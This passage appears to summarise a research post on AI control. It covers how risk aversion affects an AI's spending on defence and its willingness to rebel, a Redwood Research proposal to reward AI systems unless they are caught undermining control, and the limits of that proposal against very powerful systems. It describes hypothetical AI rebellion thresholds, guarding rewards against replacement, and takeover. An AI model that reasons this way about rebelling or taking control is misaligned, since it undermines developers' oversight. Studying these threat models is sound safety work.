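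Risk aversion also greatly increases spending on protection. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of resources and faces a rival that would take everything if it won, and the rival's strength follows a power law with α = 1. If each unit of security uses one unit of resources, a risk-neutral agent spends about 32 units and accepts a 3.2% risk of losing everything. The risk-averse agent spends about 887 and accepts a 0.11% risk, because the 113 units it keeps are worth almost as much to it as 1,000.

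Risk aversion can therefore make an agent spend heavily on defence while discouraging it from fighting for more resources. With 1,000 units, this agent would rebel only if its chance of success were at least about 99.9%. With 20 units, it can't make itself nearly as safe, and a 63% chance would be enough, even if it would lose everything if it failed. Training a system to be risk-averse may do little to prevent rebellion if its position is already insecure.

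Redwood Research proposes satisfying AI systems' preferences when they are easy to satisfy, such as a wish for a high score from a grader. Developers would look for a reward that a system values as much as a 99% chance of the easily provided outcome it wants most, and would give it that reward after every task unless they caught it undermining their control. If the system fully trusted the developers and wanted nothing harder to provide, it would have no reason to rebel unless its chance of success was above 99%. If it thought there was only a 60% chance that they would keep their promise, the threshold would fall to about 59%.

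A system that cares only about its score on the present task needs no protection after it is paid. But if it also wants to be paid for future tasks, it has a reason to guard those payments against rivals that might replace it. The post classes preferences about distant places and times as hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over what happens there. The paperclip agent has a preference of this kind. Developers could easily supply a million paperclips, but they could not promise that no future rival would ever take them.

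Developers would also have to find out what a system wants. When the post's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences, and the author was unsure how much to believe this. The author also calls the proposal "not an indefinitely scalable solution", because AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity might take control anyway. A system almost certain to win can pass the 99% threshold, and it may trust its own power to get what it wants more than it trusts its developers to keep providing it.
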